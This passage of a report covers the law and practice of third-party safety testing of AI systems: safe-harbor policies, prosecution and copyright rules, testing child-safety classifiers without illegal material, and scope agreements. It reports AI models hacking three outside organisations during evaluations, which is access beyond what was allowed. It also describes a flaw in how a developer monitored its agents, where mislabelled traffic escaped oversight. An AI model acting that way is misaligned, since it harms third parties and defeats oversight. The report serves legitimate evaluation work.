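The main objection is that safe harbors could shelter people with bad intentions. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on conduct, which the company or a court can examine afterwards, so an attacker gains nothing by claiming it. This is more convincing for the legal promise than for the technical one, because a lawsuit can wait for the facts, while an attacker can do harm through an account that stays open during the review. Longpre and colleagues ask for more empirical work on this trade-off. Their evidence that researchers avoid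 certain topics out of fear comes from informal discussions among themselves and colleagues, and they withheld details of most suspensions to protect people's anonymity. The problem is real, but the paper doesn't establish how common it is.

The proposal has had some effect. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to some academic research on model safety after reading a draft. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support, and in June 2024 *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) made the case to policymakers. But in February 2025 *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) still found no major developer with comprehensive protection. Anthropic had begun to pay for reports of universal jailbreaks, techniques that get past a model's safeguards on many subjects at once, but the risks it named were weapons of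 mass destruction and cyberattacks, not suicide or child abuse.

### HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research

HackerOne runs a platform where companies invite outsiders to report flaws, often for a reward. On 20 January 2026, it announced a standard safe harbor for AI that any of its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). The text is short, and most of it matters to anyone testing a system that protects vulnerable people.

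**Good faith.** HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* covers work to test, evaluate, investigate or correct "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome" in an AI system. "Unintended outcome" is broad enough to include a triage tool ranking an urgent message too low or a chatbot failing to offer a hotline. The researcher must use the findings primarily to make the system or its users safer, and carry out the work "in a manner designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public". Because that condition is about how the test is designed, a careful evaluator could probably keep the protection even if the test accidentally caused harm. An evaluator who sent invented emergencies to a live queue without warning anyone would struggle to argue that the test was designed to avoid harm.

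**The promises.** A company that adopts the statement makes three:

- It exempts the research, on a limited basis, from any terms of service that would interfere with it.
- It will not sue the researcher or report them, even for bypassing technical protections.
- If someone else takes legal action, it will take steps to make known that the research was in good faith, provided that the researcher asks and the company has the information.

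The third promise covers a supporting statement, but not a lawyer or money for one. None of the three promises deals directly with suspended accounts. The exemption from the terms removes the usual reason for a suspension, but if a filter still closes an evaluator's account, the evaluator gets no appeal, no deadline and no promise of reinstatement. The three promises provide what the 2024 paper calls a legal safe harbor, but only part of a technical one.

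HackerOne gives examples of conduct that may not count as good faith: withholding findings until someone pays, damaging systems unnecessarily, taking sensitive data, and copying a system to build a competitor. The statement applies only to AI systems that the company owns or controls, and only to research reported while its programme is active, so an evaluator who finds no flaw would be wise to report that too.

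HackerOne adds in its guidance to customers that a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and may not withdraw the protection retroactively. If the two sides disagree, they should look to common best practice. These terms address the complaint that Longpre and colleagues made about Anthropic and Meta, but they appear only in the guidance, not in the statement itself, so an evaluator may have trouble holding a company to them. Best practice is also a weak guide here because people who test crisis lines have very little custom to draw on, while security researchers have decades of it.

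Adopting the statement doesn't change which systems a company has opened to testing. A platform could display HackerOne's badge and still list only its website as in scope, leaving out its child-safety classifier.

HackerOne's announcement lists well-known customers, including Anthropic, General Motors and the UK Ministry of Defence, but it doesn't name any company that has adopted the statement, and a customer may use the platform without this safe harbor. New programmes get HackerOne's older safe harbor for security research by default, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. An evaluator should check the programme's own page for the badge.

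### What prosecutors and copyright officials have said

No company can promise that the state won't prosecute. The nearest thing to such a promise in the United States is the Department of Justice's May 2022 instruction to federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Crowell & Moring's *DOJ’s Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022) explains that the instruction is in the Justice Manual, the department's handbook for prosecutors. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime specialists before bringing any charge under the act. If the specialists advise against a charge, prosecutors must inform the Deputy Attorney General and sometimes need approval.

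The department's definition may not cover all safety research. It protects people who access a computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct a "security flaw or vulnerability". It is unclear whether a classifier that overlooks grooming in some languages has a "vulnerability" in this sense. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the department's language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI and wrote its own framework when none came. Its AI statement uses much the same wording as the department's, but leaves out "solely" and adds unintended outcomes to the list of things researchers test for.

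Evaluators get more protection from another part of the policy, which lists conduct that is not enough on its own for a federal charge, such as using a pseudonym on a social network that bans them or violating an access restriction in terms of service. An evaluator who poses as a distressed teenager on an ordinary chatbot account is therefore unlikely to face a federal hacking charge, even if the research has nothing to do with security. The risk is much higher for someone who gets into parts of a system that they know are closed to them, such as other users' messages.

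JD Supra's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy* points out that the DOJ's policy has no effect on civil lawsuits and that researchers can't treat it as a firm assurance. The policy also covers only the CFAA, so it offers no defence to a charge of possessing CSAM.

Copyright law creates a separate problem, because Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass the technical locks that control access to software. AI researchers asked for an exemption, with support from the Department of Justice, but the Librarian of Congress refused in 2024. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy still found the reasons encouraging, because the Copyright Office had concluded that several common techniques don't count as bypassing a lock: writing prompts that get around a model's guardrails, opening new accounts after a ban, and exceeding a limit on the number of requests.

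Most tests of a chatbot therefore don't need the exemption. But this conclusion applies only to Section 1201, so opening a new account after a ban may not violate copyright law but still breaks the operator's terms. The ruling also leaves a gap for systems that do have technical access controls. If an evaluator broke the encryption on an image detector to measure how often it wrongly flags family photographs, the existing exemption for security research might not cover the test, because its purpose would be to measure accuracy. Researchers can next ask for a change in 2027.

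Britain is further behind, because the Computer Misuse Act has no defence for good-faith research. *Computer Misuse Act reform is overdue*, by Holmes, a member of the House of Lords, describes amendments that would add one. The government committed to reform in December 2025, and the King's Speech in May 2026 included it in a wider National Security Bill. The government said the reform would help security professionals protect computer systems. Until such a bill becomes law, an evaluator depends on the operator's permission.

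Reform might not help every evaluator either. The CyberUp Campaign has proposed a defence that would let people accused of hacking argue, among other things, that the benefits of their work outweighed the harm and that they took all reasonable steps to reduce the risks (Computer Weekly, *CYBERUK ’26*, 2026). This could suit a careful test of a crisis line, but the campaign designed it for cyber security professionals, and a psychologist who studies triage tools may not count as one. Portugal changed its law in 2025 to protect some research done without permission, but only if the researcher is looking for vulnerabilities, reports them immediately and deletes any data within ten days of the repair.

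### Whose permission a test needs

An operator can waive only its own claims. HackerOne acknowledges in its statement that "third parties are not bound by this safe harbor statement."

Suppose a crisis line rents its triage tool from a vendor, which runs the model on a cloud company's servers. The crisis line signs an agreement that lets an evaluator test whether the tool ranks suicidal teenagers too low. The evaluator still needs to consider four other parties.

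The vendor's permission matters most, because its model is being tested. Its contract with the crisis line may forbid the crisis line to let outsiders probe the tool. In that case, the crisis line would break the contract by agreeing to the test, and the vendor might withdraw the tool, leaving the counsellors to answer messages in order of arrival. If the evaluator logs in to the vendor's software directly, the vendor could also call this unauthorised access to its computers, whatever the crisis line has promised. The crisis line should therefore get the vendor's written consent before the test. The evaluator also needs the crisis line's permission, because a vendor that adopts HackerOne's statement allows tests of its model but can't allow anyone to fill a customer's queue with invented emergencies.

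The cloud host matters less if the evaluator sends only a few dozen messages by hand, because the host probably won't notice them. Thousands of automated messages might look like an attack. If the host then suspended the vendor's account, every crisis line that uses the tool would lose it. Someone should check the host's rules before a large test.

The people who text the crisis line have rights over their messages. If the evaluator sees a real conversation, even by accident, the crisis line can promise not to complain, but it can't make that promise for the person who texted. Under the rules that Longpre and colleagues suggest, a researcher who comes across other people's data stops the test, reports the discovery at once and deletes all copies of the data. It is safer to arrange the test so that real messages never reach the evaluator.

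Prosecutors decide for themselves whether to bring charges. The crisis line's permission helps a great deal against a hacking charge, because it is evidence that the access was authorised, but it does not help with offences where the operator's consent is irrelevant.

Even a developer that tests its own model can run into this limit. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three outside organisations during evaluations, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. The models' task was to break into another machine on the network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic did not need permission to test its own models, but the three organisations had not agreed to take part. Two of them had not noticed the intrusion until Anthropic contacted them.

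Clear permission from the right party does not always prevent a dispute. In October 2026 the startup Cathedral reported that it had entered some of Anthropic's internal business systems while taking part in Anthropic's programme for outside researchers. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral got in through software supplied by other companies. Anthropic said Cathedral had broken the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. According to Inc. Russia, Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice.

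Both statements could be true, since a researcher can look at very little data and still leave steps out of the report. One company was judging how fully a researcher reports, and the other how much data a researcher accesses. A similar disagreement could arise on a crisis line. An evaluator who accidentally gains access to real conversations might open three to confirm the flaw and consider that restrained, while the crisis line thinks even one was too many. A rule that the evaluator opens no conversations and hands over a full log of the test would settle the matter, which "minimal access" does not.

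## Testing child-safety systems when the test material is illegal

An operator can promise not to sue an evaluator, but it can't excuse a crime against someone else. Laws against child sexual abuse material (CSAM) protect children, and the state enforces them whether or not the operator objects. An agreement that lets an evaluator make or keep such images is therefore no defence. It may help a prosecutor, because it shows that both sides knew what the test would involve.

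The obvious way to find out whether an image generator can produce abuse images is to ask it for one, but if the safeguards fail, the evaluator has created illegal material. To measure how many abuse images a child-safety classifier catches, someone has to hold a collection of them. Britain has passed a law that could permit the generator test, but it does very little to permit the classifier test.

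Grooming detectors are easier to test lawfully because the main offences concern images. Two adults who act out an invented conversation usually create no CSAM. They still need legal advice, since explicit text can break obscenity laws, and in Britain possessing a document that advises on abusing children is a crime.

### What US law forbids

Under federal law, producing CSAM of a real child carries 15 to 30 years in prison for a first offence, receiving or distributing it carries five to 20, and possessing it carries up to ten, or up to 20 if the child is under 12. The legal definition includes computer-generated images that an ordinary viewer couldn't tell from a real photograph, and pictures altered to show an identifiable child. A separate offence covers obscene depictions, including drawings, of children who don't exist. So an evaluator can't assume that an image is legal just because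 a model generated it.

None of these offences has an exception for testing. People who possess fewer than three images have a defence if they promptly destroy them or report them to the police, without showing them to anyone else. This can protect someone who receives an image unexpectedly, but an evaluator who wanted a useful sample would lose the defence at the third image. The offences also require knowledge, which protects someone like Mark Russo, who didn't know what his research dataset contained, but not an evaluator who sets out to produce or collect CSAM.

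Platforms handle this material every day, and the law permits some of that handling. A large platform that knowingly and wilfully fails to report apparent CSAM faces a fine of up to $850,000 for a first violation. After reporting, a platform must preserve the content for a year, and the REPORT Act of 2024 allows it to keep the content longer to reduce or prevent online child exploitation. This arguably lets a platform run a new classifier on files it has already reported. It doesn't let the platform give those files to an outside evaluator. The evaluator could design the test and read the scores but could not hold the images.

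The duty to report also applies during an agreed test of a generator, and the two sides can't agree to waive it. If one of the evaluator's attempts produces an illegal image, the company probably has to report both the image and the evaluator's account.

Some states, including Arkansas, have begun to make exceptions for testing in their own laws. An exception prevents prosecution only by the state that made it. Federal offences still apply to a test in Arkansas because they cover material that travels over the internet, and a neighbouring state may have no exception.

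### Developers who hold back

*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, by the Stanford team of Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Liu (2025), found that legal risk was making it harder for mainstream AI companies to test whether their models could produce CSAM. The study drew on documents from four US school districts and on 52 interviews from mid-2024 to early 2025, which covered educators, platforms, police, legislators and victims.

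Interviews can show that companies hold back and what reason they give, but not how many flaws went unfound as a result. Companies also have some incentive to stress the legal obstacle, since it excuses them for testing less. But people with no such incentive have described the same problem. The 2026 paper *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, by Kale, Portnoff and colleagues at the child-safety organisation Thorn and Carnegie Mellon University, points out that nobody knows how to test a model exhaustively for the ability to generate CSAM when researchers may not generate the material. It adds that current techniques for extracting a model's training data rely on prompting it for CSAM, which violates US law.

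OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* (2026) is among the documents that propose a federal safe harbor as the remedy. Congress would have to settle several questions that an ordinary safe harbor does not raise. It would have to decide whether to protect only developers who test their own models or also independent evaluators, who have less money for lawyers and more reason to publish bad results. It would also have to decide how the duty to report would apply, how long a tester may keep an image, and whether the exception binds state prosecutors. A law that covered only the creation of images during a test would not protect an evaluator who needs existing images to test a classifier.

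There is a serious objection to copying the safe harbors that companies offer for other research. Longpre and colleagues defend those on the ground that a company or court can examine the researcher's conduct afterwards. With CSAM, that is too late, because the image already exists, may resemble a real child, and may have been copied. An offender who is caught could also claim to be a researcher. These are good reasons to require approval before the test, as Britain has chosen to do.

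### Britain's technology testing defence

British law already had some exceptions to its ban on child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) notes defences for Ofcom and the intelligence agencies, although *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes creating or possessing CSAM as illegal "in all contexts". A person charged with possession can also argue that they had a legitimate reason. In *Atkins v DPP* (2000), the High Court accepted that academic research could be such a reason, but told courts to be sceptical and to ask whether a genuine researcher had any alternative to holding the images.

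That defence is of little use to an evaluator because it doesn't apply to *making* an image, and English courts treat downloading a picture as making one. Making an image carries up to ten years in prison. A narrower defence covers people who need to make an image to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A developer could argue that a safety test prevents crime, but relying on that argument would be a large risk.

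Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister who introduced the new defence, told the House of Lords in November 2025 that developers and safety organisations faced "significant legal jeopardy" when they tested for these risks (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025)). The resulting provisions are sections 111 and 112 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026. The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, and both sections came into force on 29 June.

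Section 111 allows the Secretary of State to make regulations that create a defence for people whom the Secretary of State has authorised, but it does not itself permit any test. There is no public sign that the government has made those regulations or authorised a tester. Until it does both, an evaluator in Britain who generates an abuse image to test a model has no more protection than before.

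Ministers have described the likely testers in general terms. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* mentions AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which finds abuse images online and works to have them removed. AISI expects the government to authorise "a small number of organisations". The government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) adds that ministers could authorise officials in the Home Office or another department. The Act doesn't exclude university teams or independent evaluators, but few of them could be authorised if the list is short.

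Parliament has to approve the regulations but has no vote on individual authorisations. One reason the government gave was that a delay could leave children at greater risk if a new tester were needed quickly. Ministers in London must consult the Scottish Government before they make regulations on matters within Scotland's powers, but don't need its consent. The UK government argued for a single system across the UK partly on the grounds that requiring consent could slow the defence down, according to the Scottish Parliament's *Third supplementary Legislative Consent Memorandum for the Crime and Policing Bill*. The committee responded that governments can also achieve consistency by coordinating separate laws.

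The offences listed in section 112 cover making, distributing and possessing indecent photographs of children, and possessing other prohibited images of them. They also cover extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images of adults. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) explains that the government widened an earlier version to include text such as advice on grooming techniques. A test of whether a chatbot would write such advice could therefore qualify.

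The list also includes a new offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI model adapted to create abuse images. That offence was not yet in force in August 2026. Once it is, an authorised tester will need the defence, because studying such a model means possessing it.

The list does not include any hacking offence. An authorised tester would still need the operator's permission to get into a system that isn't open to the public, so the scope agreement remains necessary. The defence would also not apply under American law, so a test that is lawful in London could still involve a federal crime if the model runs on servers in the United States.

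The regulations can attach conditions to an authorisation, or leave ministers to set them case by case. Ministers can also take powers to change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, to charge fees, and to create offences for breach of a condition, punishable only by a fine. It isn't clear whether a tester who breaks a condition would only be fined or would also lose the defence. Losing the defence could expose the tester to years in prison, so an evaluator should not start work until the regulations settle this.

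The Act has no rule on how testers should store the images or when they must destroy them, although the clause it replaced mentioned "the retention of information". The conditions will presumably cover both, and AISI and the Home Office plan to design them with industry, child-safety groups, police and academics. AISI expects the safeguards to prevent leaks, set limits on testing and protect researchers' wellbeing.

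The limits will involve a difficult compromise, because a small test proves little. If a generator's true failure rate is $p$ and the attempts are independent, the probability of seeing no failure in $n$ attempts is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If a system fails 1% of the time, a tester who makes 300 attempts has about a 5% chance of seeing no failures. A clean result therefore can't rule out failure rates much below 1%. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 attempts, and if the system did fail at that rate, the test would create about three illegal images on average. Offenders also look for the requests most likely to succeed, so even a large random sample could understate the risk.

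### Why the defence does not cover detectors

Section 111 is about technology that creates illegal material. It defines testing as investigating whether a technology "may have been made or adapted" to create such material or help create it, or testing whether someone could use it for that purpose. A classifier that screens uploads to a photo-sharing site does not create such material or help anyone create it, so on an ordinary reading the defence does not cover a test of how many illegal uploads the classifier misses.

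The line is less clear when a detector is part of a generator. Many image generators check each picture and block it if a classifier flags it as illegal. Testing whether such a service can produce abuse images also tests its classifier, so an authorised tester could find the classifier's weaknesses in the process. But if the tester kept the images and used them to compare the classifiers of several social networks, the purpose would have changed, and the defence probably wouldn't cover the comparison.

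This leaves a gap just as Ofcom's new measures recommend automated detection of unknown abuse images on many more platforms, because the new testing law covers a different technology. The defence for Ofcom may partly fill the gap. In the offence of possessing an abuse-image generator, it extends to people whom Ofcom employs or engages and to those who assist with its online safety work. If the older image offences are read the same way, Ofcom could commission an outside evaluator to test a detector. The evaluator would then be working for Ofcom, and an agreement with the platform alone would not be enough.

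Ofcom has a reason to organise such tests. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, it can in some circumstances require a service to use accredited technology to find CSAM, and accreditation depends on minimum standards of accuracy. A tool's sensitivity would be hard to judge without running it on real illegal images.

### Permission without a duty to test

The main political objection to the defence was that it leaves testing voluntary, so a company that expects to find something embarrassing can choose not to apply. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who campaigns for children's safety online, called the measure "permission, not obligation" in a debate on 2 March 2026 (Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026)). The children's charity NSPCC had made a similar complaint when the government announced the plan, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with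 tougher testing*.

Kidron proposed an amendment to make risk assessment compulsory. Providers would have had to reduce any risk they found within 14 days, and the National Crime Agency would have overseen companies outside the Online Safety Act. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who supported it, said providers would also have had to report risks to Ofcom within 48 hours.

Hanson replied that the amendment was unnecessary, would duplicate existing regulation and might create legal uncertainty. He said the government preferred to bring more AI services under the Online Safety Act (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026)). Lord Davies of Gower, for the Conservatives, was concerned that providers would assess themselves and that the amendment set no clear standard for judging the results. Kidron answered that Parliament usually creates a power and leaves Ofcom and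 the government to write the guidance. She also said officials had told her that the government's alternative would cover chatbots but not generative models in general.

The Act as passed doesn't contain her duty. Instead, section 248 lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act's duties to AI services. The wording is broader than Kidron feared, since it covers any internet service that can generate AI content, but it still wouldn't cover a model downloaded and run at home. Ministers must report on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they put draft regulations before Parliament first.

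Davies had a point about self-assessment, but it supports better standards rather than leaving the choice to companies. The government's answer would be stronger if the Act itself imposed the duties the government prefers. Instead, it gives ministers one power to permit tests and another to require safety measures, and neither has any effect until ministers make regulations.

### Lawful substitutes

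Most evaluators will never receive an authorisation, and those outside Britain have none to apply for. They have to test with material that is legal to hold. Kale and colleagues report that there is no public benchmark for CSAM detection and that most organisations have no access to CSAM. Testing with any legal substitute tells an evaluator only part of what they want to know.

#### Harmless proxy content

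A classifier's false alarms are fairly easy to study legally, because the evaluator needs only lawful pictures that the classifier might mistake for abuse, such as photographs of adults who look young. If the evaluator runs 100,000 such pictures and the classifier flags 100, the false-alarm rate is 0.1%, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.02 percentage points. That rate applies to the test collection, and the rate on a platform's ordinary traffic would probably be lower. Photographs of real children require consent and careful handling even when they are innocent.

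Proxies are much less useful for measuring missed abuse. An evaluator could train and test a similar classifier on another rare, well-hidden kind of image to learn whether the general method works. That wouldn't show how often the real classifier misses CSAM, because both the images and the people trying to hide them are different. Kale and colleagues also warn that the prompts researchers use to test generators may not reflect how offenders behave.

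Proxies are more useful for testing a repair to a generator. A developer can pick two harmless concepts, try to stop a model from combining them, and then request the combination as many times as needed. If the method fails, the developer has little reason to trust it with dangerous concepts, but even if it succeeds, the developer still doesn't know whether it would work on CSAM.

#### Separate tests of component concepts

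An evaluator can use separate tests to check whether a generator produces sexual images of adults and whether it produces ordinary pictures of children. The danger, which Kale and colleagues call "concept fusion", is that a model may combine two things it learned separately. A model that can't produce sexual images at all is probably fairly safe in this respect, at least until someone modifies it. If a model can produce both kinds of picture, the tests don't show whether it would combine them, and the safeguard meant to prevent this goes untested.

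The same approach partly works for a detector that checks separately for a child and for sexual content. Suppose each half catches 95% of what it should in lawful test images, and the detector flags a file only when both halves respond. The detector then catches between 90% of abuse images, if the two halves never miss the same file, and 95%, if they always miss the same files.

That range depends on the two rates holding for real abuse images, which is doubtful. The evaluator has tested the child detector on innocent pictures and the sexual-content detector on pictures of adults, but has tested neither on images that contain both a child and sexual content.

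#### Agreed test fingerprints

Antivirus companies solved a similar problem decades ago with the EICAR test file, a short, harmless file that they agreed their products would treat as a virus. Anyone can use it to check that a scanner is switched on. A platform can test its hash matching the same way. The operator adds the fingerprint of a harmless picture to its database, and the evaluator uploads the picture.

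This tests the whole route from upload to block. It can reveal that the database is out of date on some servers, or that one part of an app never checks its uploads. These faults are serious and take little effort to find this way. The operator has to make sure the test match isn't reported to a clearinghouse.

A test fingerprint doesn't show how complete the database is. It also can't properly test a classifier. An operator could program the classifier to recognise a special picture, but the test would then confirm only that it recognises that picture.

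#### Tests by a body that may hold the material

The closest substitute for a direct test is for an organisation with legal authority to hold CSAM to run the detector on its own collection. The operator or vendor gives the organisation a copy of its classifier, and the organisation returns only the scores. The evaluator can design the test and analyse the scores without seeing or possessing an image. In Britain, the police Child Abuse Image Database holds millions of files, and the IWF's analysts work with such images under an understanding between police and prosecutors.

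Thiel (2023) showed that a researcher can establish the presence of illegal images in a dataset without keeping a collection of them. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* describes how Thiel, at the Stanford Internet Observatory, searched for CSAM in LAION-5B, a public list of billions of image links that developers had used to train image generators. Thiel used hash matching and classifiers to identify suspicious entries, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection helped verify them. Outside bodies confirmed about 1,000 images as CSAM. The study did not test a detector.

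Such a test may still overstate the detector's accuracy, because an official collection consists of images already found, and the vendor may have trained its classifier on some of them. New material is harder to detect, and it is what platforms want classifiers to find. The holding body should therefore use recent files that the vendor can't have seen. The evaluator also can't view the missed images to work out what they have in common, so the body's staff would have to describe them. And a vendor may not want to hand over its model, particularly if the body develops its own detection tools.

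Kale and colleagues hope for another option, image-free auditing, in which researchers examine a generator's internal workings for signs that it could produce CSAM. Nobody has yet shown that this works for CSAM. Until someone does, an evaluator of a classifier would do best to measure false alarms on lawful images, check the upload route with a test fingerprint, and ask an authorised body to measure how much CSAM the classifier misses.

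### Protocols and the people who do the testing

Even a lawful test can produce an illegal image by accident. An evaluator who asks a generator only for adult content may receive a picture of someone who looks 15. The Tech Coalition, an alliance of technology companies that works against online child sexual abuse, has produced guidance on the legal limits of such testing and on protocols for carrying it out. A protocol matters most in the minutes after such an accident, when a security tester's usual habits are dangerous. Taking a screenshot for the report creates a second copy of the image, and sending it to a colleague is distribution.

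The two sides should agree beforehand that if illegal material appears, the evaluator will stop, copy nothing and call a named person at the operator, who will handle any report the law requires. A lawyer who knows the criminal law should approve this plan before testing begins. The evaluator also needs independent legal advice, since the operator's lawyer represents the operator.

The work can also harm the people who do it. Kale and colleagues list trauma and post-traumatic stress disorder among the risks of exposure to CSAM. Most of the evidence comes from content moderators, police and data labelers, and the effect on testers is still an open question. Testers may have a different burden from moderators because testers have to think up what an offender might ask for.

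The best protection is to show people fewer images. Software can send the prompts and a classifier can score the results, so a person looks only at doubtful cases. But this relies on a classifier whose accuracy may be unknown. Kale and colleagues also argue that image generators are particularly vulnerable to unusual prompts, so automatic testing can't yet replace people.

Changing how images appear on screen can help people who still have to view them. Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019), in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, found that showing images in greyscale reduced their emotional impact on reviewers, while full blurring made the work harder. Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, had better results when reviewers could reveal parts of a blurred image as needed. Neither study examined people who test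 AI systems for CSAM, so evaluators should treat these measures as sensible precautions and not as proof of safety.

Large platforms usually have counselling and rotation schemes for their moderators, but a university group or a two-person firm may have neither. The agreement should state who pays for counselling, including after the project ends, and how many hours a week anyone may spend on the material. Each tester should be free to leave the work without giving a reason. These protections will matter more in Britain if the government authorises only a few organisations, because the same small group of people would view most of the material.

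## What a scope agreement specifies

A scope agreement should be detailed enough for an evaluator to tell whether each message is allowed before sending it. Most of the usual clauses come from security testing. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008), from the US standards agency NIST, includes a template for rules of engagement. Two newer documents deal with the companies that build the most advanced AI models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how the companies in that industry group work with outside assessors. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes terms for evaluators who work inside such a company.

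Testers can be arrested when people read the terms differently, as a case in Iowa shows. In 2019 the state's court administration hired the security firm Coalfire to test its defences, including the physical security of courthouses. Dallas County arrested two Coalfire employees after they broke into its courthouse at night, although they had written authorisation from the state's judicial branch. TechSpot's *Iowa hired a cybersecurity firm to do penetration testing* reports that the court administration said it and Coalfire had "different interpretations of the scope of the agreement". Prosecutors later reduced the burglary charges to trespass. KGLO's *New rules for cybersecurity tests after controversial courthouse break-ins* reports that an independent investigation found "disagreements and confusion" about the contracts.

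Dallas County agreed in January 2026 to pay De Mercurio and Wynn $600,000, according to Slashdot's *County Pays $600,000 To Pentesters It Arrested For Assessing Courthouse Security*. The dispute had by then lasted more than six years. In *De Mercurio and Wynn’s Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County*, De Mercurio and Wynn (2026) say the settlement confirms that their work was authorised all along, but a settlement doesn't decide that question.

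Coalfire's terms were spread over four documents, listed in Security Boulevard's *The Beans Shall We Say Have Been Spilt* (2019). An agreement in several parts needs a clause stating which part prevails if two conflict. A small crisis line would do better with a single-page agreement.

### The system and version

The clause that identifies the system under test should give more than a product name. For a triage tool, it should give the vendor's version number, the threshold for an urgent message, any word lists, the features switched on and the rules that turn a score into a place in the queue. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) criticise testers for concentrating on the model and neglecting the system around it. In a triage tool, other software can put a caller's conversation in the wrong queue even when the score is correct.

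Tessa, the chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) took down in 2023 for giving diet advice, shows why the version matters. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that the researchers who built Tessa had tested and studied a version that could give only prewritten replies. In 2022 Cass, the company that ran it, added a feature that used generative AI to compose new answers. NEDA told WSFL that this had changed the program "without NEDA's or the researchers' knowledge". The research no longer described the chatbot that visitors to the website were using, although it was still called Tessa.

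The two organisations still disagree about whether Cass was allowed to do this. Michiel Rauws, who ran Cass, said the change was part of NEDA's contract. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that Cass had never told NEDA about the change and that NEDA would not have approved it. In a statement to Cheddar's *How Chatbots Are Replacing Humans on Eating Disorder Help Line*, NEDA said the arrangement left "zero opportunity for generative programming". Both could be partly right if the contract allowed upgrades in general terms and didn't require Cass to announce them.

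A scope agreement is clearer if it states whether the system can send a reply that nobody has approved, rather than relying on the label "rule-based". *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* points out that researchers had described the chatbot Tessa as rule-based although it also included a "proprietary AI algorithm".

The upgrade doesn't explain every complaint about Tessa. In October 2022 NEDA forwarded screenshots in which the chatbot told the head of another eating disorder charity to avoid "unhealthy" snacks. Rauws said those words came from the prewritten script. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the original team, denied that her team had written them. A dated copy of the script would have helped settle the dispute, so the vendor should agree to keep a copy of the version the evaluator tests. The evaluator also needs that copy, because repeating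 a test may require a nearly identical model and a record of the exact prompts, which the Frontier Model Forum says are often hard to get.

### Accounts and entry points

This clause lists the accounts and phone numbers the evaluator will use and the routes they may test. A system can work on one route and fail on another. In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues describe one flaw it found: the monitoring covered only traffic that the system attributed to one product, so mislabelled traffic escaped it. A test using only correctly labelled traffic would have missed this. A crisis line's text number and webchat may also run on different software, and an evaluator with permission to test one shouldn't assume that permission covers the other.

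NIST recommends that each tester have a separate account, which the organisation closes when the test ends. The operator can then tell testers from attackers, which NEDA and Cass struggled to do when traffic to Tessa surged. NIST also calls for an "exclude list" of systems that nobody may test. For a crisis line, that list would include counsellors' case notes and any backup centre that takes its overflow.

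### Permitted and forbidden methods

NIST advises organisations to list prohibited activities in a way that "leaves no room for interpretation". A ban on "harmful messages" is too vague, because people can disagree about what counts as harmful. A crisis line could instead forbid the evaluator to name a real person, describe a child in danger, or give a real address, since a counsellor might send an ambulance there. The crisis line and the evaluator should also decide in advance what the evaluator does if a counsellor asks whether the conversation is a test.

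Permitted methods are harder to list. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three purposes of outside assessment: confirming a developer's own results, testing its claims by different methods, and supplying expertise it lacks. A vendor who expects the evaluator only to confirm its results may object when the evaluator tries to trick the model, so the agreement should state the purpose. But if the vendor approves each technique, the evaluator can try only attacks the vendor has already thought of. A short, exact list of forbidden acts and a broader description of permitted ones give the evaluator more room without endangering callers.

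### Volume, rate and hours

The number of test messages should follow from what the evaluator hopes to show. Suppose a crisis line wants evidence that its triage tool misses fewer than 1% of urgent messages. As with the tests of an image generator, a tool with a 1% miss rate has a $0.99^n$ chance of a clean result in $n$ independent tests. The evaluator needs that chance to be below 5%:

$$0.99^n < 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n > \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

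So 299 tests without a miss support a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence.

If each test took a counsellor half an hour, 299 tests would take about 150 hours of counsellor time. Running one an hour, day and night, would take more than twelve days. In the earlier queue calculation, that rate eventually raised the mean wait on the busy line from 20 minutes to about 50. Testers should therefore do most of the testing on a copy of the tool, which can score the messages without sending any to a counsellor.

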